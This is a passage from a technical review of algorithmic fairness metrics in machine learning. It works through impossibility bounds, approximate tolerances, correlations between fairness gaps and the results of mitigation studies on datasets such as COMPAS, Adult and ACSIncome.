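In practice, analysts accept small gaps, so the size of the unavoidable violations matters. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound that is easier to calculate. For a calibrated score,

w × (gap in average score among positives) + (1 − w) × (gap among negatives) ≥ base-rate gap × mean absolute error

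Both gaps are absolute differences. The mean absolute error is the average distance between score and outcome in one group, and w is the base rate of the other group.

With a base-rate gap of 0.2 and a mean absolute error of 0.4, the weighted gaps must total at least 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Two gaps of exactly 0.08 would meet this bound and stay within the usual tolerance of 0.1, so an impossibility theorem alone does not mean that a model must fail an audit. Miscalibration can also lower the bound. If the average score is 0.04 above the base rate in one group and 0.04 below it in the other, the bound no longer requires any gap among positives or negatives.

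The bound can be loose. For the two-valued score in the last example, the mean absolute error in group A is 0.37, which gives a minimum of 0.07, but the weighted gaps add up to 0.15.

For the other two pairs, the minimum depends on accuracy in different ways:

- **Independence and calibration.** For a calibrated score, the gap in average scores always equals the base-rate gap, here 0.2, however accurate the score is.
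- **Independence and separation.** The selection-rate gap plus the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps must be at least the base-rate gap times the difference between TPR and FPR. For groups A and B this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and for a perfect classifier it would be 0.20.

Better prediction therefore eases the conflict between separation and calibration, but makes the conflict between separation and independence worse.

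### Perfect correlation between incompatible metrics

Groups A and B can show why a correlation is no evidence of compatibility. All gaps here are A minus B. If group B's TPR stays at 0.70 and its FPR at 0.20, and both rates are higher by d in group A, then the TPR gap, the FPR gap and the average odds difference all equal d. Group A's selection rate is 0.45 + d and group B's is still 0.35, so the statistical parity difference is d + 0.10.

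| d | Odds gap | Statistical parity difference | Sum of the two absolute gaps | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Across these models, the signed odds gap and the signed statistical parity difference have a correlation of exactly 1, yet no model brings both to 0. If both groups had a base rate of 0.50, the statistical parity difference would be d instead of d + 0.10. The correlation would still be 1, but the model with d = 0 would satisfy both metrics. A correlation of 1 therefore does not show whether two metrics are compatible. These two conflict only because of the constant 0.10, and adding a constant to one metric does not change its correlation with the other.

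The absolute gaps have a correlation of 1 among models with positive d and −1 among models with d between −0.10 and 0. In that interval their sum stays at 0.10, the minimum allowed by the bound above, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. Someone who relied on the first correlation and chose the model in this interval with the smallest statistical parity difference would get the one with the largest odds gap.

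As d falls from 0.20 to 0, the first two metrics improve, but predictive parity worsens throughout and the PPV gap doubles. No value of d that keeps the rates between 0 and 1 brings the PPV gap to 0.

Rivas and Frank observed a reversal of this kind on Adult. They trained logistic regression models under increasingly strict limits on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities, then tested the models on inputs altered to cause errors. The selection-rate gap fell from 15.4 percentage points at the loosest limit to 0.3 at the strictest, while the TPR gap went from 9.8 points in men's favour to 19.9 points in women's favour. The TPR gap was close to zero at an intermediate limit, where the selection-rate gap was still 9.2 points. Balanced accuracy fell from 71% to 59% over the same range.

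The exact point of the reversal is uncertain, because the TPR gap again varied by about five points between splits. But the average TPR gap changed sign in all eight combinations of model and attack strength that Rivas and Frank tested, and in 18 of the 24 individual runs.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) made a broader comparison and found that fairness metrics usually improve together. It applied eight mitigation methods to 32 tasks, and across the 256 combinations, the changes in the statistical parity difference, the TPR gap and the average odds difference were positively correlated. The example predicts this for models that start with large gaps in the same direction, since mitigation then reduces all three until one of them reaches zero. The correlation does not show how many models went past that point.

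### Equally accurate models

Accuracy can also change the sign of a correlation, in this case between separation and sufficiency. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that a weighted sum of the PPV and FOR gaps plus a weighted sum of the TPR and FPR gaps equals a fixed total:

total = squared error × (group A's share of actual positives − its share of actual negatives)

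The squared error comes from predicting, for each person, the overall share of positives among people who received the same decision. The weights depend on the group sizes and on how many people the classifier selects from each group. A gap gets more weight where both groups have many members.

The next table compares the running example with a second classifier that has the same total numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so both classify 76% of people correctly.

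| | Running example | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TPR in A and B | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.47 |
| FPR in A and B | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.09 |
| PPV in A and B | 0.78, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| FOR in A and B | 0.27, 0.14 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| Weighted TPR and FPR gaps | 0 | 0.0375 |
| Weighted PPV and FOR gaps | 0.0375 | 0 |

The total is 0.0375 for both classifiers. The running example satisfies separation, so its total consists only of PPV and FOR gaps. The second classifier satisfies sufficiency, so its total consists only of TPR and FPR gaps. Among models with the same squared error, the two weighted sums have a correlation of −1, provided they vary.

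When models differ in accuracy, both sums can shrink together. Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of model on COMPAS with varying numbers of features, and the total fell as models gained features and became more accurate. A benchmark that includes both weak and strong models could therefore show a positive correlation between separation and sufficiency, even though at a given level of accuracy one can improve only if the other worsens. The sums keep the signs of the gaps, so large gaps in opposite directions can cancel and leave a small total.

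### Finite checklists

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that an auditor cannot establish fairness, in the sense they use, by checking any finite list of metrics. In their theorem, each criterion compares the two groups' averages of some function of people's features, such as income or whether the classifier selects them. If the groups' features have different distributions, then for any finite list of satisfied criteria, some other criterion fails. This is true even when the base rates are equal, and similar versions cover error rates and calibration.

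A simple case makes the result plausible. Suppose everyone in one group earns $40,000, while half of the other group earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000. Both groups have an average income of $40,000, but the share of people earning more than $50,000 is zero in the first group and half in the second.

The proof represents the difference between the groups' distributions as a vector and each criterion as a direction. The gap on a criterion is the dot product of the two, so a criterion is satisfied when its direction is perpendicular to the difference. Suppose every criterion on the list is satisfied but the difference is not zero. The direction of the difference is then perpendicular to every criterion on the list, and it is itself a criterion that fails, because a nonzero vector is never perpendicular to itself.

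The theorem assumes that the representation can tell any two distributions apart and that the groups differ. The general conclusion also requires features that can take infinitely many values. If there are only d possible combinations of feature values, d − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough to establish that the groups have the same distribution.

A short list of criteria can also detect most, but not all, of a difference. Matsui Smola and Smola chose criteria along the directions in which people's features vary most. They needed 12 criteria on Adult, 2 on COMPAS and 30 on California census data to detect 90% of the squared difference.

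Matsui Smola and Smola call what remains "residual unfairness". That name is accurate only if every difference between the groups is unfair, which is too strong as a general rule. The overall difference they estimated correlates most with hours worked on Adult and with age on COMPAS. A bank does not treat anyone unfairly just because its male and female applicants work different hours on average, and the failed criterion may have no connection with its lending decisions. Miconi sensibly suggests checking proposed fairness measures against a perfect predictor, a test that statistical parity fails. Matsui Smola and Smola themselves write in an appendix that whether a difference matters for a particular decision depends on the application.

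The premise is more reasonable when there is reason to distrust the features. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) contrasts mechanisms that treat people with similar observed features similarly and mechanisms that treat groups equally, and argues that each suits a different view of the world. If heavier policing has inflated one group's arrest records, a classifier that uses prior arrests can carry that unfairness into its decisions. But this argument depends on evidence about how the police produced the records, and it does not extend to every other feature on which the groups differ.

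Even without the premise, the theorem implies that auditing with ten criteria that point in nearly the same direction may rule out little more than auditing with one of them, because they all miss nearly the same differences.

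## When conflicting metrics can be approximately satisfied together

The impossibility theorems rule out exact equality on conflicting metrics at once, but a lender or a court may accept small gaps. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much this tolerance helps in satisfying the metrics together. They argue that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points between groups can be acceptable, depending on the use, and that the theorems are less restrictive in practice than researchers assume.

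### Relaxing exact equality

Bell and colleagues start with FPR, FNR and accuracy, because this combination has a simple solution. If every gap has the same tolerance γ, all three metrics can be within it only if one group's error rates satisfy

|FPR − FNR| ≤ 2γ / base-rate gap

On a chart of FNR against FPR, the qualifying pairs form a band around the diagonal. With a tolerance of 0.05, the band covers 44% of the chart when the base rates differ by 0.40, 75% when they differ by 0.20, and all of it when they differ by 0.10 or less.

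These figures exaggerate the progress made against the theorems, because the three metrics were never incompatible. A classifier whose FPR and FNR are both 0.20 in both groups has an accuracy of 0.80 in both, whatever the base rates. Bell and colleagues nevertheless present the combination as a version of the impossibility result, with equal base rates and perfect prediction as the only exceptions. Half of the band also consists of error rates worse than random guessing.

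The problem is harder when PPV replaces accuracy. Bell and colleagues found no formula for this case, so they used a computer to count the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that meet a given tolerance, with every rate rounded to a whole percentage. Over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.10. At 0.05, they found many such combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 0.20. Higher PPVs allowed somewhat more combinations.

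They also report that solutions are most common when both base rates are near 0.50. Rounding may explain part of this pattern. A classifier with a TPR and a PPV of 0.60 has an FPR of exactly 0.40 if the base rate is 0.50, so the program counts it. If the base rate is 0.49, the FPR is 0.384, and the program leaves it out because 38.4 is not a whole percentage.

### How much tolerance a base-rate gap requires

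A direct calculation avoids this problem. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, then

PPV gap = TPR × FPR × base-rate gap / (product of the two selection rates)

The third column of the table gives this gap for a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.20. If an auditor also tolerates small gaps in TPR and FPR, this gap can be smaller. The last column gives the smallest tolerance that all three gaps can meet when the two groups' TPRs average 0.70 and their FPRs average 0.20.

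| Base rates | Base-rate gap | PPV gap with equal error rates | Smallest shared tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 and 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.041 |
| 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.178 | 0.075 |
| 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.106 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.124 | 0.060 |

Groups A and B, in the third row, can therefore meet a tolerance of 0.10 on all three metrics, but not a tolerance of 0.05. The first and last rows have the same base-rate gap, but the last requires almost three times the tolerance. When positives are rare, most of the people selected are false positives, and a small change in the base rate has a large effect on the PPV.

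Better prediction narrows the PPV gap that remains when error rates are equal. If the FPR in groups A and B were 0.05 instead of 0.20, the gap would be 0.076 instead of 0.178.

### A search on five datasets

Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in real data from Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school records, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and US census surveys. These gave 32 pairings of a prediction task with a sensitive attribute.

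For each pairing, Bell and colleagues used an optimisation program, rather than a trained classifier, to select a fixed number of people. The program had access to everyone's true outcome and maximised the PPV, up to a cap of 0.70, while keeping the ratios of the groups' FPRs, FNRs and PPVs between 0.8 and 1.2. Bell and colleagues counted a selection size as workable if the ratio limits did not lower the PPV. They reason that if a suitable set of people exists, some model can select it, since a function could list its members.

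At least one selection size worked in 29 of the 32 pairings, and every size worked in 15. The table shows a range of results, ordered by the ratio of the highest base rate to the lowest.

| Task and attribute | Lowest and highest base rate | Ratio | Share of people the program could select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by race | 41.7%, 50.0% | 1.20 | Any |
| Income, by sex | 35.8%, 47.1% | 1.32 | Any |
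| Travel time, by race | 48.5%, 69.2% | 1.43 | 5–55% |
| English exam, by urban or rural area | 9.4%, 17.4% | 1.84 | 5–20% |
| Diabetes risk, by sex | 44.8%, 90.1% | 2.01 | 5–10% |
| Loan default, by education | 10.5%, 25.4% | 2.41 | None |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4.3%, 10.7% | 2.50 | None |
| German exam, by urban or rural area | 8.6%, 27.0% | 3.15 | None |

The three failures have the three highest ratios of all 32 pairings. This explains why the search failed on the Ukrainian exam, where the difference was 6 points, but succeeded on the diabetes data, where it was 45 points. It also fits the experiment's design, which limited ratios. The experiment does not test the 5-point tolerance that Bell and colleagues recommend in their discussion. Its tolerance for PPV was much looser, and values of 0.70 and 0.56 would pass.

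They conclude that selecting fewer people makes fairness easier to achieve. A less welcome reason for this is that a program that selects very few people misses nearly all the positives in every group, so a limit on the FNR ratio hardly restricts it. In the diabetes data, suppose the program selects 5% of people, with a PPV of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.039 for both sexes. The base rates then imply a TPR of 0.112 for men and 0.010 for women, so a man at risk is 11 times as likely to be selected as a woman at risk. But the FNRs are 0.89 and 0.99, a ratio of 0.90, which is within the limit.

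The PPV cap also affected some results. In the census task on mobility, 78% of people are positives, so a selection with a PPV of 0.70 is worse than a random one. The cap required at least 30% of those selected to be negatives, but only 22% of the population are, so the program could not select more than about 73% of people. When groups were defined by sex, the workable range ended at 70%, consistent with this limit. When Bell and colleagues raised the cap to 0.85, every selection size worked.

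Dividing people by both race and sex cannot narrow the largest gap in base rates and may widen it, so Bell and colleagues expected fewer solutions. On the income task, the workable range shrank as expected, from 5–50% to 5–35%. It grew on two of the other four census tasks, and they do not explain why.

### Trained classifiers

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that Bell and colleagues assume a classifier can produce any assignment of labels. A real classifier can base its decisions only on people's features. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) shows that a classifier that always gives the same decision to people with the same data sometimes cannot satisfy even equalized odds alone.

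Jiang and Dobriban therefore started from a trained neural network. They worked out which pairs of TPR and FPR its scores could produce in each group, searched those pairs for the most accurate combination that met the fairness limits, and randomised some decisions to achieve it. They set a tolerance of 0.05 for selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV, and tested the results on held-out data. The table gives their results for five groups in ACSIncome, a census dataset. The middle two rows come from an existing method that targets one criterion at a time.

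| Classifier | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | TPR gap | FPR gap | PPV gap | FOR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Adjusted for statistical parity | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Adjusted for equalized odds | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Adjusted for all four metrics | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

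This is better evidence than the search by Bell and colleagues, and it shows larger losses. Accuracy fell by ten points, and the FOR gap, which the method did not limit, almost tripled. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.61, the FOR gap rose from 0.03 to 0.15, and the PPV gap stayed at 0.07. Jiang and Dobriban generously count 0.07 as a success because it is within two standard deviations of 0.05. Even an optimiser with access to the test outcomes reached only 0.62 accuracy on COMPAS and 0.69 on ACSIncome, so most of the loss comes from the fairness limits rather than the method.

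Adding a limit on the FOR gap often yielded no solution at a tolerance of 0.05. The tolerance was then raised to 0.10 and applied only to the gaps in TPR, PPV and FOR. On ACSIncome, accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, and the FPR gap, now unrestricted, rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

An earlier paper, *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022), used integer programming to pursue statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, and reported improvements on all three with little loss of performance. When Jiang and Dobriban tested this method on COMPAS, it reduced the selection-rate gap only from 0.28 to 0.26, and accuracy still fell to 0.63. Jiang and Dobriban developed a rival method, so their comparison deserves some caution, but the remaining gap is far from the target.

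### Combinations that hold exactly

Some combinations of metrics can be satisfied exactly. *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) catalogues these combinations for seven definitions: equal selection rates, TPRs, FPRs, PPVs, FORs and accuracy, and treatment equality (an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives).

They call a combination possible if it holds exactly for a wide range of base rates and still lets every count in the confusion matrices vary. A possible combination is maximal if adding any other definition would make it impossible. All 21 pairs are possible, but only five of the 35 triples are, and no set of four is. The 12 maximal combinations are the five possible triples and the seven pairs that belong to none of them.

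Three of the triples show how different these combinations can be:

- **Equal TPR, PPV and treatment equality.** Any two of these imply the third. Equal TPRs fix the ratio of true positives to false negatives, and equal PPVs fix the ratio of true positives to false positives, so the ratio between the two kinds of error must also be equal. The triple is really only two requirements.
- **Equal TPR, FPR and accuracy.** With unequal base rates, this requires the FPR to equal the FNR. It is the diagonal at the centre of Bell and colleagues' band.
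- **Equal selection rates, TPR and FPR.** As shown earlier, unequal base rates leave only lotteries and other decisions unrelated to the outcome. Defrance and De Bie acknowledge that this is undesirable, but their definition of "possible" does not require a useful classifier.

A combination of metrics can also be possible and non-degenerate but still undesirable. Equal FPRs and PPVs seem a natural choice for COMPAS, since both concern people wrongly marked as high risk. Defrance and De Bie use base rates of 0.54 for black defendants and 0.43 for white defendants. With these rates, unless there are no false positives, equal FPRs and PPVs make accuracy for black defendants 0.46/0.57, or about 81%, of accuracy for white defendants. If the tool classified 70% of white defendants correctly, it would classify only about 56% of black defendants correctly.

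### Calibration with weaker error constraints

Two other possibility results keep the scores calibrated and relax the requirement on errors. Reich and Vijaykumar require equal error rates only in the decisions. The running example can meet this requirement at a cutoff of 0.50 but not at 0.70, which is above B's PPV of 0.60. More informative data can allow it to be met at more cutoffs.

They tested a version that equalises only TPRs on US survey data, predicting whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. The most accurate model would have approved 79.5% of creditworthy people with more education and 66.1% of those with less. Their method approved 72.7% of both and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Leaving out sensitive features raised the loss by 14% and lowered both approval rates, to 60.3% and 51.8%. The method gives up equal predictive values, randomises some scores,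 and guarantees equal rates only at the cutoff or range of cutoffs it was designed for.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) applies the error constraint to the scores themselves. Its version of the FPR is the average score of actual negatives, and its version of the FNR is 1 minus the average score of actual positives. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem rules out equalising both across groups with calibrated scores, but calibrated scores can sometimes equalise one of them, or one weighted sum of the two. To do this, Pleiss and colleagues randomly pick some members of the group with the lower error and replace their scores with the group's base rate, which makes predictions worse for that group.

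This can make a group's scores far less accurate. In the earlier example of calibrated scores, both groups have an FNR of 0.30, but the FPR is 0.30 in A and 0.13 in B. Replacing half of B's scores raises its FPR to 0.21 but also raises its FNR to 0.50. B's FPR reaches 0.30 only when everyone in B has the same score. Pleiss and colleagues found that on COMPAS, even giving everyone in a group the same score would not equalise the FPRs. Reich and Vijaykumar succeeded on COMPAS because they equalised the error rates of decisions, and many different sets of calibrated scores can lead to the same decisions.

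### Possibility without correlation, and correlation without possibility

Possibility results and correlations do not imply each other. A possibility result shows that suitable models, or at least suitable error rates, exist, whereas a correlation describes the models in a particular sample.

The ACSIncome results show that two fairness metrics can be approximately satisfied together even when they are not positively correlated. Among the first three classifiers in the table, the selection-rate gap and the PPV gap have a correlation of −0.99. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but anyone who saw only these would conclude that reducing one gap increases the other. The fourth classifier has smaller gaps on both metrics. The sample didn't include it because neither single-criterion adjustment is designed to produce such a model.

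For the reverse case, the earlier example of perfectly correlated metrics ruled out only exact equality. Calibrated scores can rule out a tolerance as well. Take Pleiss and colleagues' error rates and keep A's FPR and FNR at 0.30. Calibration forces B's FNR to be 7/3 of its FPR. Suppose researchers test four models for B:

| FPR in B | FNR in B | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
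| 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The two gaps have a correlation of exactly 1 in the sample, whether signed or absolute. Yet no calibrated model for B can bring both gaps below 0.12, the level reached with an FPR of 0.18 and an FNR of 0.42. They can both meet a tolerance of 0.10 only if predictions for A improve.

### Tolerances and the people affected

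Bell and colleagues advise setting the tolerance in advance, in consultation with stakeholders and experts. This is good advice, but none of these studies asked the people subject to the decisions how large a gap they would accept. Feasibility also cannot determine which tolerance is acceptable. Jiang and Dobriban raised the tolerance for the FOR until a solution appeared, which is reasonable in an experiment but does not make the larger gap any fairer.

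The choice between differences and ratios also affects whether a metric counts as approximately satisfied. Bell and colleagues used ratios because differences can hide large disparities between low rates. But false positive rates of 0.40 and 0.48 pass their ratio test, even though the second group has 80 more false positives per 1,000 actual negatives.

Small gaps can add up over several decisions. Suppose a qualified applicant from one group has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent hiring stages, and one from another group has an 85% chance. The gap at each stage is within a tolerance of 0.05, but their chances of passing all three stages are 73% and 61%.

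Meeting several tolerances at once can also put most of the burden on one group. In the earlier table, groups A and B reach the shared tolerance of 0.075 only if A has the lower TPR (0.66 compared with 0.74) and the higher FPR (0.24 compared with 0.16). If the classifier selects people for loans, an auditor sees three small gaps, but two of them harm A. Its creditworthy applicants are more likely than B's to be refused, and its applicants who will default are more likely than B's to receive loans they cannot repay.

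A gap in the recorded data may differ from the gap people experience. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual metrics then indicated parity, but data from an audit study still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

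## Whether reducing one gap reduces the others

Correlations between metrics would be most useful if reducing one gap also reduced the gaps correlated with it. Systems that accept several fairness constraints become very slow as the number of constraints grows, so a team could save a lot of work by targeting only one gap. Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) built a tool on this idea. Tests of mitigation methods support the idea fairly well for gaps in selection rates and error rates, but not for gaps in predictive values.

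### Sampling models to estimate correlations

The tool needs many models that differ in fairness, and it gets them by varying the training data:

1. Split the data at random into training and test records, and sort the training records into four cells: the positives and the negatives in each of two groups.
2. Draw four random numbers between 0 and 1 and rescale them to add up to 1. These are the shares of a new training set that will come from each cell.
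3. Draw records from the cells in those shares, with replacement, and train a model on them.
4. Compute 16 fairness metrics on the test set, but discard the model if its accuracy is below 0.5.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,000 models, then compute the Pearson correlation between every pair of metrics.
6. Repeat everything 30 times with new splits, and average the correlations.

If a new training set contains unusually many positives from group B, the model tends to select more people from B. Step 2 therefore has much the same effect as moving one group's threshold, which shifts that group's selection rate, TPR and FPR together. The correlations describe models that differ in this way.

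All models in a round are evaluated on the same test set, which removes the noise from changing test sets. But the accuracy filter is weak. About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a model can pass even if it is much less accurate than one that predicts a low income for everyone. Anahideh and colleagues also report small margins of error after 30 rounds, but these only show that the average is stable for this way of generating models, and another way could give different correlations.

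The tool groups the metrics by picking one at random and adding every metric whose correlation with it is at least a chosen threshold, τ. It repeats this with the remaining metrics. It runs the whole procedure several times, keeps the grouping with the fewest clusters, and uses the metric it picked first in each cluster as that cluster's representative.

Each member of a cluster must correlate with the representative, but the members need not correlate with each other. At τ = 0.5, the value used in the published examples, two members could have a correlation as low as −0.5.

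Anahideh and colleagues tested five types of model on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. The correlations varied with both the dataset and the model. They were generally weaker for neural networks, which needed more representatives than linear models as a result, and adding layers tended to increase the number further. The researchers attribute this to the more complex decision boundaries that neural networks can learn. Representatives chosen for a logistic regression may therefore be a poor choice for a neural network that replaces it.

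### One gap counted as two

Anahideh and colleagues then reduced the gap in one representative metric at a time with exponentiated gradient reduction, which trains a model under a fairness constraint. On German Credit, reducing the equal opportunity or equalized odds gap also reduced correlated gaps such as the statistical parity difference. They report similar results on COMPAS when they targeted equal opportunity or statistical parity.

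They also report a strong negative correlation between the equal opportunity gap and the FNR gap, and conclude that reducing the first increases the second. That cannot happen, because the two gaps are always the same size. If two groups have TPRs of 0.70 and 0.50, raising the lower one to 0.65 reduces both gaps from 0.20 to 0.05.

The correlation is negative only because the two gaps have opposite signs. Since the tool only groups metrics that are positively correlated, it puts these two in different clusters and would lead a user to trade off two measures of the same gap. Oddly, the FNR ratio, which uses the same two FNRs, is among the metrics that improved when the team targeted equal opportunity.

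The list of 16 metrics is also partly redundant, because it includes both the PPV gap and the FDR gap, which always have the same size. Its "error difference" divides each group's errors by the total number of people in both groups, so it partly measures group size. For example, groups of 800 and 200 people that both have a 20% error rate would have an error difference of 0.12.

On German Credit, reducing the equalized odds gap made predictive parity worse, even though the correlation between the two was only 0.02. A near-zero correlation therefore did not mean that mitigation would leave the other metric unchanged, though German Credit is a small dataset and chance may explain some of the change.

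### Why the correlation does not give the size of the effect

Anahideh and colleagues offer a lemma to justify using representatives. They argue that if mitigation reduces the representative's gap by ε, it reduces another gap in the cluster by r × ε, where r is the correlation between the two gaps. At τ = 0.5, cutting the representative's gap by 0.10 should therefore cut every other gap in its cluster by at least 0.05.

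The proof assumes this relation instead of deriving it, and it leaves out the scales of the metrics. The slope of the best-fitting line through the models is not r but

r × (standard deviation of the other metric / standard deviation of the representative)

Suppose that 10% of each group are actual positives and that the groups always have equal FPRs. The selection-rate gap is then a tenth of the TPR gap, and the correlation between the two gaps is 1. Reducing the TPR gap by 0.20 reduces the selection-rate gap by 0.02, but the lemma predicts a reduction of 0.20. Dividing each metric by its standard deviation would fix this.

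Even with rescaled metrics, the line describes only an average. The paper assumes that pairs of metrics follow a bivariate normal distribution. Under that assumption, if r is 0.5 and two models are picked at random, the one with the lower value on one metric also has the lower value on the other only two thirds of the time. At r = 0.9, this rises to 86%.

A deeper problem is that mitigation may change models in a different way from whatever made the sampled models differ. In the five made-up models from earlier, which differ only in the threshold for group B, statistical parity difference and TPR gap have a correlation of 0.996. The next table shows two ways to close model 1's TPR gap. One is to lower B's threshold, which gives model 3. The other is to collect better data on B, so that the classifier finds more of B's positives without selecting more of B's negatives. Gaps are B minus A.

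| | Model 1 | Lower threshold for B | Better data on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR in B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FPR in B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| TPR gap | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| FPR gap | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Statistical parity difference | −0.265 | −0.10 | −0.205 |
| PPV gap | 0.03 | −0.18 | 0.08 |

The lemma predicts that the statistical parity difference will shrink by 0.199 in both cases, but it shrinks by 0.165 with the lower threshold and by only 0.06 with better data. The PPV gap moves in opposite directions in the two cases. The correlation doesn't show which of these results to expect, because that depends on how the team closes the gap.

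Anahideh and colleagues tested their method under favourable conditions. Exponentiated gradient reduction trains a series of models with different penalties for errors, which is close to changing the mix of groups and outcomes in the training data, as the researchers' sampling does. A correlation found across models is more likely to hold under an intervention that resembles the way the researchers produced those models.

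### Eight mitigation methods on 32 tasks

*Software Fairness Dilemma* provides more direct evidence because it found positive correlations between the changes that mitigation caused in the statistical parity difference, the TPR gap and the average odds difference. Chen and colleagues tested eight mitigation methods on 32 tasks, each combining one of four model types with one of eight pairings of dataset and sensitive attribute, such as Adult and sex. For each method and task, they averaged 20 runs and subtracted the original gap from the mitigated one. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the changes in each pair of metrics across the 256 combinations of method and task.

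These metrics share terms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Pooling the tasks also contributes to the agreement, because models that start with large gaps on all three metrics have more room to reduce each one. The study also did not measure predictive parity or the FOR gap, the two metrics most likely to diverge from the rest.

The study's average selection and error rates for each group give a better idea of how far the gaps fell together. The next table shows the privileged group's average minus the unprivileged group's for six of the methods.

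| Method | Selection-rate gap | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.108 | 0.005 | 0.099 |
| Reweighing | 0.061 | −0.015 | 0.024 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 0.073 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| FairSMOTE | 0.065 | −0.018 | 0.020 |
| LTDD | 0.077 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| MAAT | 0.085 | 0.020 | 0.051 |

All six methods brought all three average gaps closer to zero, but by very different amounts. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that its predictions reveal little about a person's group, almost closed the average TPR gap but hardly changed the FPR gap. Equalized odds post-processing also halved the selection-rate gap, which it does not target. These averages are signed, so gaps in opposite directions on different tasks partly cancel.

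Reweighing and FairSMOTE, which adds synthetic training records to balance the groups and outcomes, moved the average TPR gap slightly past zero but left a selection-rate gap of about 0.06. Selecting more people from the unprivileged group would then narrow the selection-rate gap but widen the TPR gap.

The gaps fell together because most methods had the same effect as moving the groups' thresholds. They significantly lowered the privileged group's selection rate in 52% of the 256 cases and raised the unprivileged group's in 64%. The unprivileged group's TPR rose in 56% of cases and its FPR in 61%. Selecting more people this way usually lowers a group's PPV, so these methods may well have widened the PPV gap on tasks where the unprivileged group started with the lower PPV.

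In one of the study's comparisons, the results differed across the three metrics. Chen and colleagues set a separate threshold for the unprivileged group so that its selection rate matched the privileged group's, and compared this with MirrorFair, the strongest of the eight methods. The table gives the number of tasks on which matching selection rates did significantly better or worse than MirrorFair.

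| Metric | Better than MirrorFair | No significant difference | Worse than MirrorFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| TPR gap | 1 | 10 | 21 |
| Average odds difference | 2 | 12 | 18 |

This shows that someone choosing between two mitigated models by statistical parity would often get the one with the larger TPR gap, despite the positive correlation among the 256 changes. It does not show that matching selection rates made the TPR gap worse than it was before any mitigation.

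### Post-processing for a single criterion

A natural test is to target one criterion and measure another. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which chooses a separate threshold for each group, in eight evaluations covering areas that included criminal justice, lending, health and education. It tested statistical parity and equalized odds constraints separately. Its main results report each constraint's effect only on the metric it targets, so they do not show whether equalizing error rates also reduced the selection-rate gap.

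The paper nevertheless treats these results as evidence that the metrics diverge. For one model of student performance, the equalized odds constraint reduced the equalized odds gap by 64%, while the statistical parity constraint reduced the statistical parity gap by only 9%. Each figure measures a constraint's effect on its own target, so the comparison shows that one constraint worked better than the other. Both gaps could still have fallen under either constraint.

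The paper's evidence on how the equalized odds constraint affects a metric it did not target comes from Folktables, a set of US census data on income. The table covers the groups whose selection rate under a gradient boosting model was initially less than 0.8 times the rate for white respondents, and gives this ratio before and after the constraint.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.72 | 0.83 |
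| Multiracial | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| American Indian | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| Other | 0.42 | Just under 0.80 |

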